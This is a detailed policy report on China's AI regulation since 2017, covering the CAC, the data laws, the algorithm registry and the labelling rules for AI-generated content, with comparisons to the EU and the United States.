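# China's AI regulation since 2017 and how its gaps compare with those of the EU and the United States

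## The national plan, the regulators and the data laws, 2017 to 2021

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through separate rules, most of which cover a single technology. Since 2022 its agencies have issued binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services open to the public, and AI companions. For AI agents they have so far issued policy documents and standards. As of December 2026 the country has no general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads most of this work. The rules get their legal force largely from three statutes on cybersecurity and data that the national legislature passed between 2016 and 2021.

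A model is the trained core of an AI system, made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer adjusts by training on data. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The provider is the company that offers an AI service to users, whether or not it trained the underlying model. Most duties under China's AI rules fall on the provider. An AI agent can plan and carry out tasks with tools, such as a browser or a payment account, while an ordinary chatbot only produces content. Three Chinese agencies issued a policy document on agents in May 2026.

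Observers describe China's AI regime as very strict or as full of gaps, and both can be right, since a rule can be strict about one thing and not cover a closely related one. In comparing China with the European Union (EU) and the United States, this report defines a gap as a system, an actor or a harm that no binding duty covers. This definition depends heavily on which rules are binding, and Chinese law is fairly precise about that.

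### Which documents bind

The Legislation Law, which the National People's Congress (NPC, the national legislature) amended in March 2023, divides lawmaking power among state bodies and ranks the documents they produce, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on that year's session. Rank matters most when somebody breaks a rule, because the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) ties the power to punish to it. National standards follow a track of their own. Leaving out local legislation, the picture is this:

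| Document | Issuer | Penalties it can create | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | NPC or its Standing Committee | Any, including detention | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the cabinet) | Any that does not restrict personal freedom | Internet Information Service Management Regulations |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries, or the CAC | Warnings, notices of criticism and limited fines; it can also detail penalties that a higher law contains | Generative AI measures of 2023 |
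| Plan, notice or policy opinion | State Council, ministries, Party bodies | None | The 2017 AI plan |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | None alone; statutes supply them | The 2025 standard on labelling AI content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | None | The 2025 security standard for generative AI services |

The State Council's 2021 notice on the penalty law caps the "limited fines" in the third row, those that rest on a departmental rule alone, at 100,000 yuan (roughly US$14,000). The cap rises to 200,000 yuan if the breach harms people's life and health or financial safety, and a ministry needs the State Council's approval to go higher. The fine also may not exceed what a law or regulation sets for similar conduct. The notice forbids drafters from disguising a penalty as another administrative measure, and any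 penalty that an agency sets in a plan or an opinion is void.

A CAC rule on AI carries the heaviest penalties where it covers conduct that a statute already punishes, because the CAC can then apply the statute's fines, which run to millions of yuan. Where the rule creates a duty that no statute backs, the offender risks a warning and a fine that is trivial for a large platform. This is the main reason to include the cybersecurity and data laws in an account of AI regulation, and the strongest practical argument for a general AI statute.

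Policy opinions are not part of this system. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from DigiChina, a translation and analysis project at Stanford University, classifies administrative agencies' opinions and notices as not legally enforceable. Companies still read them closely because ministries and local governments take their tasks and spending priorities from them, and a binding rule often follows.

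Everyone must comply with a mandatory standard, while the state only encourages the use of a recommended one. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators and the makers of network products to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards. Although recommended standards are legally voluntary, regulators often use them to test whether a company has met a vaguer duty in a binding rule. A company that ignores the standard then has to prove its compliance some other way.

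### The regulators

The CAC began in May 2011 as an office inside the State Council's information office, set up to clean up online content. In 2014 it merged with the staff office of a Communist Party leading group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, and the State Council authorised it to manage online content and enforce the rules. A reorganisation in March 2018 turned the leading group into a Party commission and listed the CAC under the Party's Central Committee as "a single institution with two nameplates", one for the Party and one for the state.

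That dual status has legal consequences, because departmental rules normally come from State Council agencies and the CAC is not formally one. According to DigiChina's account of the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Law refers to "CAC provisions" instead of using the usual phrase for departmental rules, which leaves some doubt about the legal status of the CAC's own rules. For AI this probably matters little in practice, since the CAC publishes its rules as departmental rules and has issued the main AI ones jointly with ministries whose power to make them is undisputed. The CAC's lack of openness matters more in practice. It does not publish its internal structure, its budget or the annual disclosure report that regulations require of administrative agencies.

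The best-known example of the CAC's reach is its action against DiDi, a ride-hailing company. In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review two days after DiDi had raised US$4.4 billion in New York, and then ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps. A year later it fined the company US$1.2 billion under the three data and security statutes, but withheld the full decision, citing national security. Quartz's *How did China's top internet regulator become so powerful* quotes Xia Hailong, a Shanghai lawyer, as saying that neither the US nor the EU has a single department with comparable authority.

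Other agencies share the field, and most AI rules carry several signatures.

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises telecoms and promotes industry. It turned the 2017 national plan into a three-year programme for 2018 to 2020 within five months, with concrete metrics, as DigiChina's *Translation* of that programme shows.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, writes the five-year plans and steers investment. It co-signed the generative AI measures.
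- The Ministry of Science and Technology runs research programmes and has led on AI ethics.
- The Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, enforces cybersecurity duties. A decree of September 2018, which DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018) contains in English, regulates police inspections of internet companies.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition, consumer protection and product quality, and it oversees the body that publishes national standards.
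- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes most of the AI security standards. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, whom the encyclopedia article *Cyberspace Administration of China* cites, counts it among the bodies under the CAC's direct authority.

The CAC can therefore shape both the rule and the technical test for meeting it.

### The 2017 plan and the ethics documents

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It is mainly an industrial plan, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020 China was to match the most advanced countries, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan and related industries worth more than 1 trillion. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies, with the core industry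 above 400 billion yuan and related industries above 5 trillion. By 2030 it is to be the world's primary AI innovation centre, with the core industry above 1 trillion yuan and related industries above 10 trillion.

Each step also has a legal target. The plan called for initial ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" by 2020. It called for the initial establishment of AI laws and regulations by 2025, along with a capability to assess and control AI security, and for more comprehensive laws and norms by 2030.

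China met its 2020 target for ethical norms and made substantial progress toward its 2025 target, with several departmental rules on AI and a working system of security assessment for public services. It had no statute devoted to AI, so whether it met the 2025 target depends on how strictly one reads "laws and regulations", a phrase Chinese officials often use loosely for any binding rule.

The plan also calls for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing and assigning responsibility, and faster safety legislation for autonomous driving and service robots. Supervision is to have two tiers, one for the design of algorithms and one for their application, and to cover a system from design through development to use. Among the risks, the plan gives priority to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The State Council also said openly that it expected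 AI to help officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so maintain social stability.

The list prioritized driving and robots, which looks odd in hindsight because the first departmental rule devoted to an AI technology, in 2022, dealt with recommendation algorithms. The chapter on implementation also looks odd because it gives the CAC no role. It puts a leading group on science and technology reform in charge and places the implementation office inside the science ministry. In early 2018, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich 2018) described a bureaucracy only just "lurching into motion" behind companies that had invested long before.

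In June 2019 an expert committee on AI governance set up by the science ministry published eight ethical principles, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI. They are harmony and friendliness to humans; fairness; inclusion and sharing; respect for privacy; security and controllability; shared responsibility; open cooperation; and "agile governance", meaning that officials should adjust the rules as the technology changes. In September 2021 the same committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which contain six basic requirements and eighteen more specific norms, grouped under management, research and development, supply, and use.

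The 2021 code goes further than the principles on human control. To keep AI under meaningful human control, it provides that people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with a system at any time and shut the system down. Researchers should avoid bias in data collection and algorithm design, and suppliers should tell users what a product does and what its limits are. As a statement of values, the code covers most of what European and American ethics guidelines of those years cover. But no company can be fined for breaching it. Neither the code nor the principles are a departmental rule, so under the penalty law neither could have created a fine. If a gap is the absence of a binding duty, a harm that only these two texts address is still a gap.

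### What the three statutes add

The Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017 and did not originally mention AI. An amendment that took effect in 2026 added an article on AI, renumbered many of the others and raised the fines. The original law still covered nearly every company with an online AI service, because it applied to "network operators". DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the law defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one.

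Network operators must run a graded security system, keep network logs for at least six months and have an emergency plan. Those that let users publish information or send instant messages must collect their real identities (original Article 24). The original Article 47, which matters most for later AI rules, requires an operator that discovers information whose publication the law prohibits to stop its transmission, delete it, keep a record and report to the authorities. The original Article 12 lists prohibited content, ranging from subversion and separatism to obscenity and false information that disrupts economic or social order. If the operator refused to correct a failure, or the case was serious, Article 68 of the 2017 text provided for a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, and officials could close the website or cancel its licence. Since the 2026 amendment, the fine can be well above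 500,000 yuan. The CAC coordinates, while the telecoms and police departments enforce the law within their own fields.

The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021 and covers all kinds of data, including data that identify no one, such as machine, map or market data. It requires officials to classify data by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause. Handlers of "important data" must assess risks periodically and report the results, and stricter rules apply to "core" data that bear on national security or vital parts of the economy. The state can review any data activity that may affect national security, and the result cannot be appealed (Article 24). According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the law, fines are 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for ordinary breaches of the security duties, up to 2 million for refusing to correct them or causing a large leak, and up to 10 million for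 violating the core data rules.

For AI, this law chiefly governs training data, since collection, storage and processing all count as data handling. Article 28 also sounds like AI regulation, as it requires the development of new data technologies to benefit people's well-being and conform to social morals and ethics. Article 45 sets fines for breaches of Articles 27, 29 and 30, but no fine applies to Article 28, so there is little to enforce it.

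The third statute comes closest to an AI law. The Personal Information Protection Law has applied since 1 November 2021, including to companies abroad that offer services to people in China or analyse their behaviour. It defines automated decision-making as the use of computer programs to analyse and evaluate a person's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit and to make decisions. Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) then does three separate things:

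1. Companies that use personal information for automated decisions must keep the decision-making transparent and the results fair. They may not treat people unreasonably differently on price or other terms. Chinese consumers had complained for years about platforms that charged loyal customers more.
2. Anyone who pushes information or marketing to individuals this way must also offer a version that ignores their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse.
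3. Where an automated decision may significantly affect a person's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation, and can refuse a decision that the company makes by automated means alone.

The comparable EU provision, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law has no such list of exceptions, and its ban on unfair pricing has no direct counterpart in Article 22. US federal law had no general equivalent in 2021, though credit statutes require lenders to give reasons for rejecting an applicant.

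The Chinese right has limits too. Article 24 does not define a significant impact. A company can also avoid the right to refuse by putting a person at the end of the process, because the text does not require that person to do more than approve what the program proposes. The European article has much the same weakness, though EU regulators have insisted that the human involvement be real. Article 24 also applies only to the use of personal information, so it does not cover systems that can do great harm without evaluating any individual, such as one that controls a power station or writes malicious code.

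The law's remaining chapters, in the text on the legal portal China Justice Observer, give the right some force. A company must assess the impact of automated decision-making before it starts, and keep the report for at least three years (Articles 55 and 56). If the company rejects a person's request, that person can sue, and in a claim for damages the company must prove it was not at fault. For serious violations, the authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and bar the responsible managers from senior posts. The 50 million yuan ceiling is 500 times the maximum fine a departmental rule can normally set by itself. Article 62 instructs the CAC to develop special personal information rules for new technologies, including face recognition and AI. That gave the CAC an express statutory mandate for AI, but only for personal information.

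All three statutes treat the state differently from companies. A government body that breaks the Personal Information Protection Law faces an order from a higher body and discipline for the officials responsible, but no fine. The cybersecurity and data laws have similar clauses. So a police force that uses AI to monitor people has legal duties, but its superiors decide what happens if it breaches them.

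### Where the public-opinion trigger comes from

The phrase that decides which AI services must undergo a security assessment comes from controls on online news that predate all of the AI rules. In October 2017 the CAC issued rules for news services that introduced new technology. Providers had to assess any addition that had "a news or public opinion nature or social mobilization capabilities", in the wording of DigiChina's *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). "Social mobilization" means the power to get people to act together. After its own assessment, the provider had to ask the internet authorities for an official one, which could take 45 working days, and it could not use the new function while serious risks remained.

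A year later the CAC extended the idea from news to online services in general. It issued the rules jointly with the police ministry, according to Sabio's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services*, and they took effect on 30 November 2018. The definition in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, live streams, mini-apps and similar functions. It also covers any other service that provides a channel for public opinion or can incite the public to specific activities.

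A provider must carry out the assessment when it launches such a service, when new technology or a marked growth in users causes a major change in the service's public-opinion properties or mobilisation capacity, when unlawful content spreads and existing safeguards struggle to contain it, or when the authorities demand it in writing. For a launch or a technical change, the provider must submit the report to the local internet and police authorities before the service goes online. In the other cases it has 30 working days. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. Officials then review the report on paper and can inspect the company.

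These rules were milder than the ones for news in one respect, because they do not make the provider wait for a verdict. They carry no fine of their own. If a company refuses to comply, officials issue a public notice that its service poses security risks, supervise it more closely, and punish it under other laws if they find unlawful activity. Analysts at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media policy, thought the rules reflected a wish to prepare for shocks from new technology. That reading fits the text, which makes a change of technology enough to require a new assessment.

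Apart from the protection of personal data, almost everything in the assessment concerns the control of speech and of the people who speak. The provider must examine its security and moderation staff, its checks on users' real identities, its logs and its records of what users post. It must also examine how it would stop unlawful content and the "risk of losing control over social mobilization", how it handles complaints, and how it would help regulators, police and state security bodies. It does not have to examine whether the service is accurate, discriminates or could be used to build a weapon.

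The CAC later wrote the same phrase into its rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, where it determines who must file with the regulator and who must pass a security assessment. A chatbot that anyone can use fits fairly easily within the open-ended half of the definition. The test depends on a system's reach to the public and not on its capability or danger, so a small local gossip forum meets it from the day it opens. A bank's credit-scoring program that decides on millions of loans does not meet it, as long as the program gives customers no channel for expressing themselves, and its duties come from the Personal Information Protection Law instead. A laboratory that trains a very capable model and keeps it in-house also falls outside the test, and the data laws would bind it only in how it handles its data.

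## Recommendation algorithms and the filing registry, 2022

The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, China's first binding rule on a single AI technology, cover the software that decides what people see on their phones. The CAC and three other agencies issued them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Sheehan (2024) points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in them. The provisions still matter for AI because they created the registry in which companies later had to file their synthetic media tools and chatbots.

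### News feeds, prices and delivery riders

The dispute over recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Toutiao's algorithm gave each reader a different stream of stories. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app did not try to teach its users values and needed no editor-in-chief. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, responded in a 23 December editorial that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary. Its website published three attacks on recommendation algorithms in three days in September 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. According to Sheehan, the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but with Toutiao there was no such person.

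Food delivery came into the rule after a magazine investigation. In September 2020 *Renwu* published a long article on the riders who worked for Meituan and Ele.me, which together had 98% of the market. The platforms' algorithms set the route, time limit and pay for each order, and had cut the times so far that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic. The article caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one, and in August the CAC included a clause on workers in its draft of the Provisions. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted the clause. In the same years police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes, so any protection riders got came from regulators rather than bargaining.

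Price discrimination was an older grievance. Here the CAC repeated for platforms the ban already in the Personal Information Protection Law.

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an annotated English translation, shows two notable changes made after other agencies and companies commented on the draft. The final text added an article against using algorithms for monopolistic conduct, probably at the request of the market regulator, which co-signed the Provisions. It also dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels a platform attaches to people to predict what they want. No other article deals with bias against groups of users.

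### What providers must do

The Provisions cover five kinds of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter search results, and dispatch work or make decisions. The Provisions apply when a company uses one of these to provide information to users online in mainland China. They therefore cover a delivery platform's system for sending orders to riders, but probably not a program used only by a company's own staff.

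Article 17 gives users three rights. Companies must offer them either recommendations that ignore their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users can see and delete the tags used to personalise their feed. If an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests, the company must give them an explanation.

A platform may not manipulate its topic lists or search results, hide information, or use algorithms to fake likes and comments (Article 14). It must also have a mechanism for manual intervention, and must fill its front page, trending searches and pop-up windows with content that fits "mainstream value orientations" (Article 11). Together, the two articles forbid a company to steer public opinion for its own ends but require it to steer opinion in the direction the Party wants. A platform also needs a permit to carry news, may not generate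 fake news, and may only pass on news from organisations on the state's approved list. It can personalise which approved story a reader sees first but cannot go outside the list, which largely settles the dispute with Toutiao.

Platforms must offer minors a suitable mode, withhold content that could lead them to copy dangerous behaviour, and avoid inducing addiction. They must watch for fraud against older people and make services easy for them to use. Platforms that dispatch work must protect workers' pay and rest and improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, hours and rewards. None of these duties has a numerical standard. Article 20, for example, sets no maximum shift or minimum delivery time, so a platform and a regulator can reasonably disagree about whether an algorithm complies.

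The penalties also differ, and not in the way a reader would guess from the importance of the duties.

| Duty | Articles | Sanction in the Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| No models that induce addiction or overspending | 8 | Warning, then a fine |
| No fake engagement or rigged rankings | 14 | Warning, then a fine |
| Off switch, tag controls, explanation | 17 | Warning, then a fine |
| Filing, and display of the filing number | 24, 26 | Warning, then a fine |
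| Mainstream values on front pages and trending lists | 11 | None; other laws and rules apply |
| News permit and approved sources | 13 | None; other laws and rules apply |
| Minors, older people, workers, prices | 18–21 | None; other laws and rules apply |
| Security assessment | 27 | None; other laws and rules apply |

The fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the maximum is the normal ceiling for a departmental rule. It applies only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, and officials can then also temporarily bar the service from posting new content. The fine is too small to deter a company of ByteDance's size, but the suspension could.

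When the Provisions leave a breach to other laws, the penalty depends on whether another law covers it. Pricing breaches fall under the Personal Information Protection Law, which carries much larger fines. But labour law covers riders poorly, because it mainly protects employees and many riders have no proper employment contract. Article 20 is binding, so this report does not count it as a gap, but it may be the weakest duty in the Provisions.

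### One filing, step by step

The registry opened in 2022, and the CAC published the first thirty filings that August. One of them came from Weibo, a microblogging service, for "hot search", its list of trending topics. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, worked out much of the procedure from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, add the later templates. For a service like Weibo's the steps are these:

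1. The company checks whether it has to file. The duty falls on services with public-opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity, and the CAC's 2018 assessment rules list microblogs by name. Delivery apps are a less obvious case, but Meituan and Ele.me both filed.
2. It files within ten working days of starting the service. By the text of Article 24, then, a company may launch first and file afterwards.
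3. It identifies itself with a business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, a signed letter of commitment and its website registration.
4. It describes the algorithm, names every open-source and self-built dataset used in training along with the source, and states whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information.
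5. It uploads a security self-assessment on a CAC template. There are seven templates. The one for ranking algorithms asks how the company reduces risks, protects users' rights, manages content and keeps the results diverse. The one for dispatch algorithms drops content and diversity, and asks instead how the company evaluates the system's decisions and secures the model.
6. It links the algorithm to a product, giving the path by which users reach it, the number of monthly active users, the personalisation controls and the protections for young people.
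7. The CAC has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete it must grant the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. The company then displays the number in its app with a link to the public information.
8. The company reports any change within ten working days, and cancels the filing within twenty if it closes the service.

Little of this information is made public. The CAC publishes the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, the purpose and a short account of how the algorithm works, but withholds the dataset list, the self-assessment and the technical description. According to Weibo's public entry, its trending list ranks topics by the sum of their search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed this. The formula as they report it has no term for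 the manual intervention that Article 11 requires, which is arguably what a reader would most want to know about a trending list in China. The CAC releases the entries in batches as Word documents, not in a searchable database.

### What a description can show

Pi and colleagues compared this system with the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. They examined both countries' legal texts, templates and guidance under five headings (aims, legal basis, scope, information required, and publication and upkeep), then counted the public entries.

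By November 2025 China's registry had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, while the UK's had roughly eighty. The British register is mandatory for central government and publishes nearly everything, but it has no penalties or review. The Chinese registry covers companies and has penalties, but it publishes very little. Chinese citizens cannot use it to look up the algorithms that a ministry or police force uses, and the British register does not include those of companies such as TikTok.

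The British entries were public, but that did not make them reliable. Pi and colleagues examine the entry for a police tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse. It lists 46 risk factors and includes a promise of an impact assessment before deployment. As of 2025 the assessment had not appeared, and the fact that the police had put the tool on hold could be found only in other sources.

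Tools for generating content, including the chatbots that go through a stricter process under the 2023 rules, account for about 87% of entries in China's registry. That leaves about 740 entries for all the feeds, rankings, search engines, filters and dispatch systems in the country. Three quarters of the organisations had filed a single algorithm, and Tencent had filed the most, with 33. Subsidies explain part of the totals, since Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm. The regulator can use the registry to see which companies are in the market and whom to contact.

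Pi and colleagues go further and describe the Chinese system as approval before release, with filing as a condition of market access. That description fits generative AI but fits recommendation algorithms less well, because Article 24 allows ten days' grace and their appendix classes the review of ordinary algorithm filings as a procedural check. Some app stores now refuse new apps without a filing number, which makes filing a precondition in practice for apps that need one. But checking that the documents are complete does not establish that they are true, and what officials do with the contents could not be observed in the study.

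Even an accurate filing can leave out the information an official needs to judge an algorithm's effects. According to Meituan's public filing, its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest, but all four could be too short. To find out, an official would need the distribution of actual time limits, the accident records and the rate of late deliveries. Similarly, a news feed's behaviour depends on what the model has learned and what users click on that day, so a list of datasets and a paragraph on the ranking method do not show what a fifteen-year-old sees after an hour of scrolling.

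So a registry of descriptions does not show how a system behaves, though it may help regulators ask about it. Sheehan and Du make the best case for the registry, arguing that officials previously did not know what information they lacked and that the filings give them a framework for demanding more. Officials also lacked technical expertise. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to resort to metaphors to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Article 28 lets the agencies carry out their own security assessments and obliges companies to supply technical help and data, but how often the agencies use these powers for recommendation systems is not public.

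### Enforcement by campaign

The CAC's public activity consists of campaigns. In an article translated by Cowhig (2026) in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*, Zhuang Rongwen, who signed the Provisions as head of the CAC, counts more than sixty special operations between 2021 and 2025. He mostly reports removing content and punishing accounts.

One of the campaigns dealt directly with algorithms and ran from 24 November 2024 to 14 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance of typical algorithm issues*. The four agencies behind the Provisions targeted feeds that show people more of the same, rigged trending lists, price discrimination and the treatment of gig workers. Platforms had to vary their recommendations, add a "not interested" option and disclose the principles behind their trending lists, according to China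 Daily. Delivery companies had to reveal how they estimate times and plan routes, and to hear riders' appeals over delays caused by accidents or bad weather. The Provisions already required much of this in general terms. The agencies had to ask for it again almost three years later, which suggests that filing had not made platforms comply.

In January 2026 the CAC introduced a more specific measure, a trial "negative list" of forbidden algorithm practices for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing. MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reported that it called in 19 platforms to urge them to comply. By the CAC's count, 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 commitments by May, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Several promised not to allocate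 orders by a rider's age, gender or past record, and not to charge customers different prices for the same product based on their browsing history or purchasing power. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reported that platforms had also largely ended fines for late deliveries. The CAC conceded that some companies had corrected only selected problems or were waiting for competitors to move first.

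The figures come from the regulator and the promises from the companies, and no outsider has measured whether riders have more time or customers pay equal prices. Still, the list addresses company behaviour more directly than the registry does. For example, riders can check whether they are fined for lateness.

Fines are a small part of enforcement. In 2025 the CAC's local offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). Those totals cover all internet rules, so the share that concerned algorithms is unknown. Heavier sanctions may come through a State Council regulation, which can set higher fines than a departmental rule. In July 2026 the CAC proposed expanding the Council's basic regulation on internet services from 27 articles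 to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).

### The European and American counterparts

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is the closest parallel. Online platforms, except small ones, must set out in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them (Article 27). Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling (Article 38). China's off-switch requirement is broader because it applies to providers of every size. The EU has no equivalent of China's duty to promote mainstream values.

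The European law does much more to reveal what a system does. The largest platforms must assess each year how their services, including their recommenders, contribute to risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and damage to public debate, and must reduce those risks. Independent auditors check them annually, and a version of the audit report becomes public. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it, and approved researchers can obtain data to study the risks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. These rules don't guarantee good audits, and the companies pay their own auditors. But China has no independent audit of recommendation algorithms and no data access for researchers, so outsiders there can examine only the public registry entry and the app itself.

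The EU covers workers and prices in other laws. A directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to tell workers about automated decisions and to have people review the important ones. EU consumer law requires sellers to disclose that an algorithm has personalised a price but does not forbid personalised pricing, so the Chinese rule is stricter on this point.

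The United States has no federal law on recommender systems. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act would have given users a feed that ignores their personal data, but neither the 2019 nor the 2021 bill passed. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a platform that deceives people about its algorithm, but not one that only declines to explain it. California and New York have passed laws against addictive feeds for minors, and New York makes sellers disclose prices that an algorithm sets from personal data. The First Amendment limits how far any American legislature can go. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its main feed as protected expression, so a duty like China's Article 11 would almost certainly fail in an American court. A federal law letting users turn off personalization would have a better chance, since it leaves the choice to them.

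## Synthetic media and the labelling of AI content, 2022 to 2026

China's labelling rules began in 2019, when a rule on online audio and video required a prominent label on inauthentic footage made with deep learning. The rule set no technical standard for "prominent", according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a 2026 article from the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL). From March 2022 the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions also required platforms to label synthetic content that had no label. In November 2022 the CAC, the MIIT and the police ministry issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which extended the duty to all kinds of content and put it mainly on the companies that offer synthesis tools. The Labelling Measures of 2025 and a mandatory national standard then specified what a label looks like, including the height of its letters.

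### Supplier, provider and user

Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The definition in the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) includes question-and-answer dialogue. Government agencies issued the Provisions five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so China already had binding rules for such chatbots when they reached the country. The Provisions took effect on 10 January 2023.

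China's 2022 deep synthesis provisions divide duties among three parties. If an app clones voices with another company's model, the model's supplier is the "technical supporter", the app company is the service provider, and the person who uploads a recording is the user.

- The supplier and the provider must both protect the training data and review their algorithms periodically. Because the tool generates voices, both must also assess its security or hire someone to do so. The same applies to tools that edit faces, or that generate scenes bearing on national security or the nation's image.
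- Only the provider must verify users' identities, check what they put in and what comes out, keep logs, report illegal content, refute false information and label the output.
- The user may not make prohibited content or fake news, and nobody may remove a label.

The provider can verify a user by phone number, identity card or the state's online identity service, and must not let unverified users publish. This makes it easier for the police to trace users, whether they are satirists or fraudsters using cloned voices.

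Article 14 requires a company that offers face or voice editing to prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice they are editing and get that person's separate consent. It does not require the company to check that users have done so, so an app could probably comply with a pop-up notice. The consent duty comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which exempts individuals who handle personal information for private or family purposes. A victim can still sue under the Civil Code, which protects people's likenesses and voices, and Chinese courts have ruled for people whose voices companies had cloned.

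The Provisions require services to mark everything they generate in a way that does not interfere with use (Article 16). They also require a conspicuous label where content might confuse or mislead the public (Article 17), as with chatbots, cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. They do not specify a size, position or file format for these marks and labels, and they set no fines of their own, leaving punishment to other laws.

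### What a label looks like

The CAC, the MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued the Labelling Measures in March 2025. They took effect on 1 September 2025 together with the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives in English. The standard sets the form of the visible label for each type of content:

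| Content | Visible label |
|---|---|
| Text | Wording such as "AI-generated", or a small raised "AI", at the start, end or middle |
| Image | Wording at an edge or corner, in letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice at normal speed, or a short-long-short-short rhythm (Morse code for "AI"), at the start, end or middle |
| Video | Wording at an edge or corner of the opening frame, also at least 5%, for at least two seconds |
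| Virtual scene | Wording at an edge or corner of the opening frame, also at least 5% |
| Chat window | Wording on constant display beside the content or elsewhere in the window |

The hidden label is text in the file's metadata, the descriptive data in its header. The field, which has "AIGC" (AI-generated content) in its name, holds a 1 if AI generated the content, a 2 if AI may have done so and a 3 if someone only suspects it. It also holds the provider's name or code and a unique number for the item, followed by the same two entries for the platform that distributes it. A digital watermark, which hides a signal in the picture or sound itself, is optional.

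Under Article 9 of the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a user can lawfully get a file without a visible label only by asking the provider for one. The provider may supply it if the service agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling, and must keep a log for at least six months. The file must still carry the hidden label.

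When someone uploads a file, the platform goes through these steps:

1. If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform adds a notice that the content is AI-generated.
2. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the notice is that it may be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice is that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.
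4. If the platform finds nothing, the post goes up without a notice.

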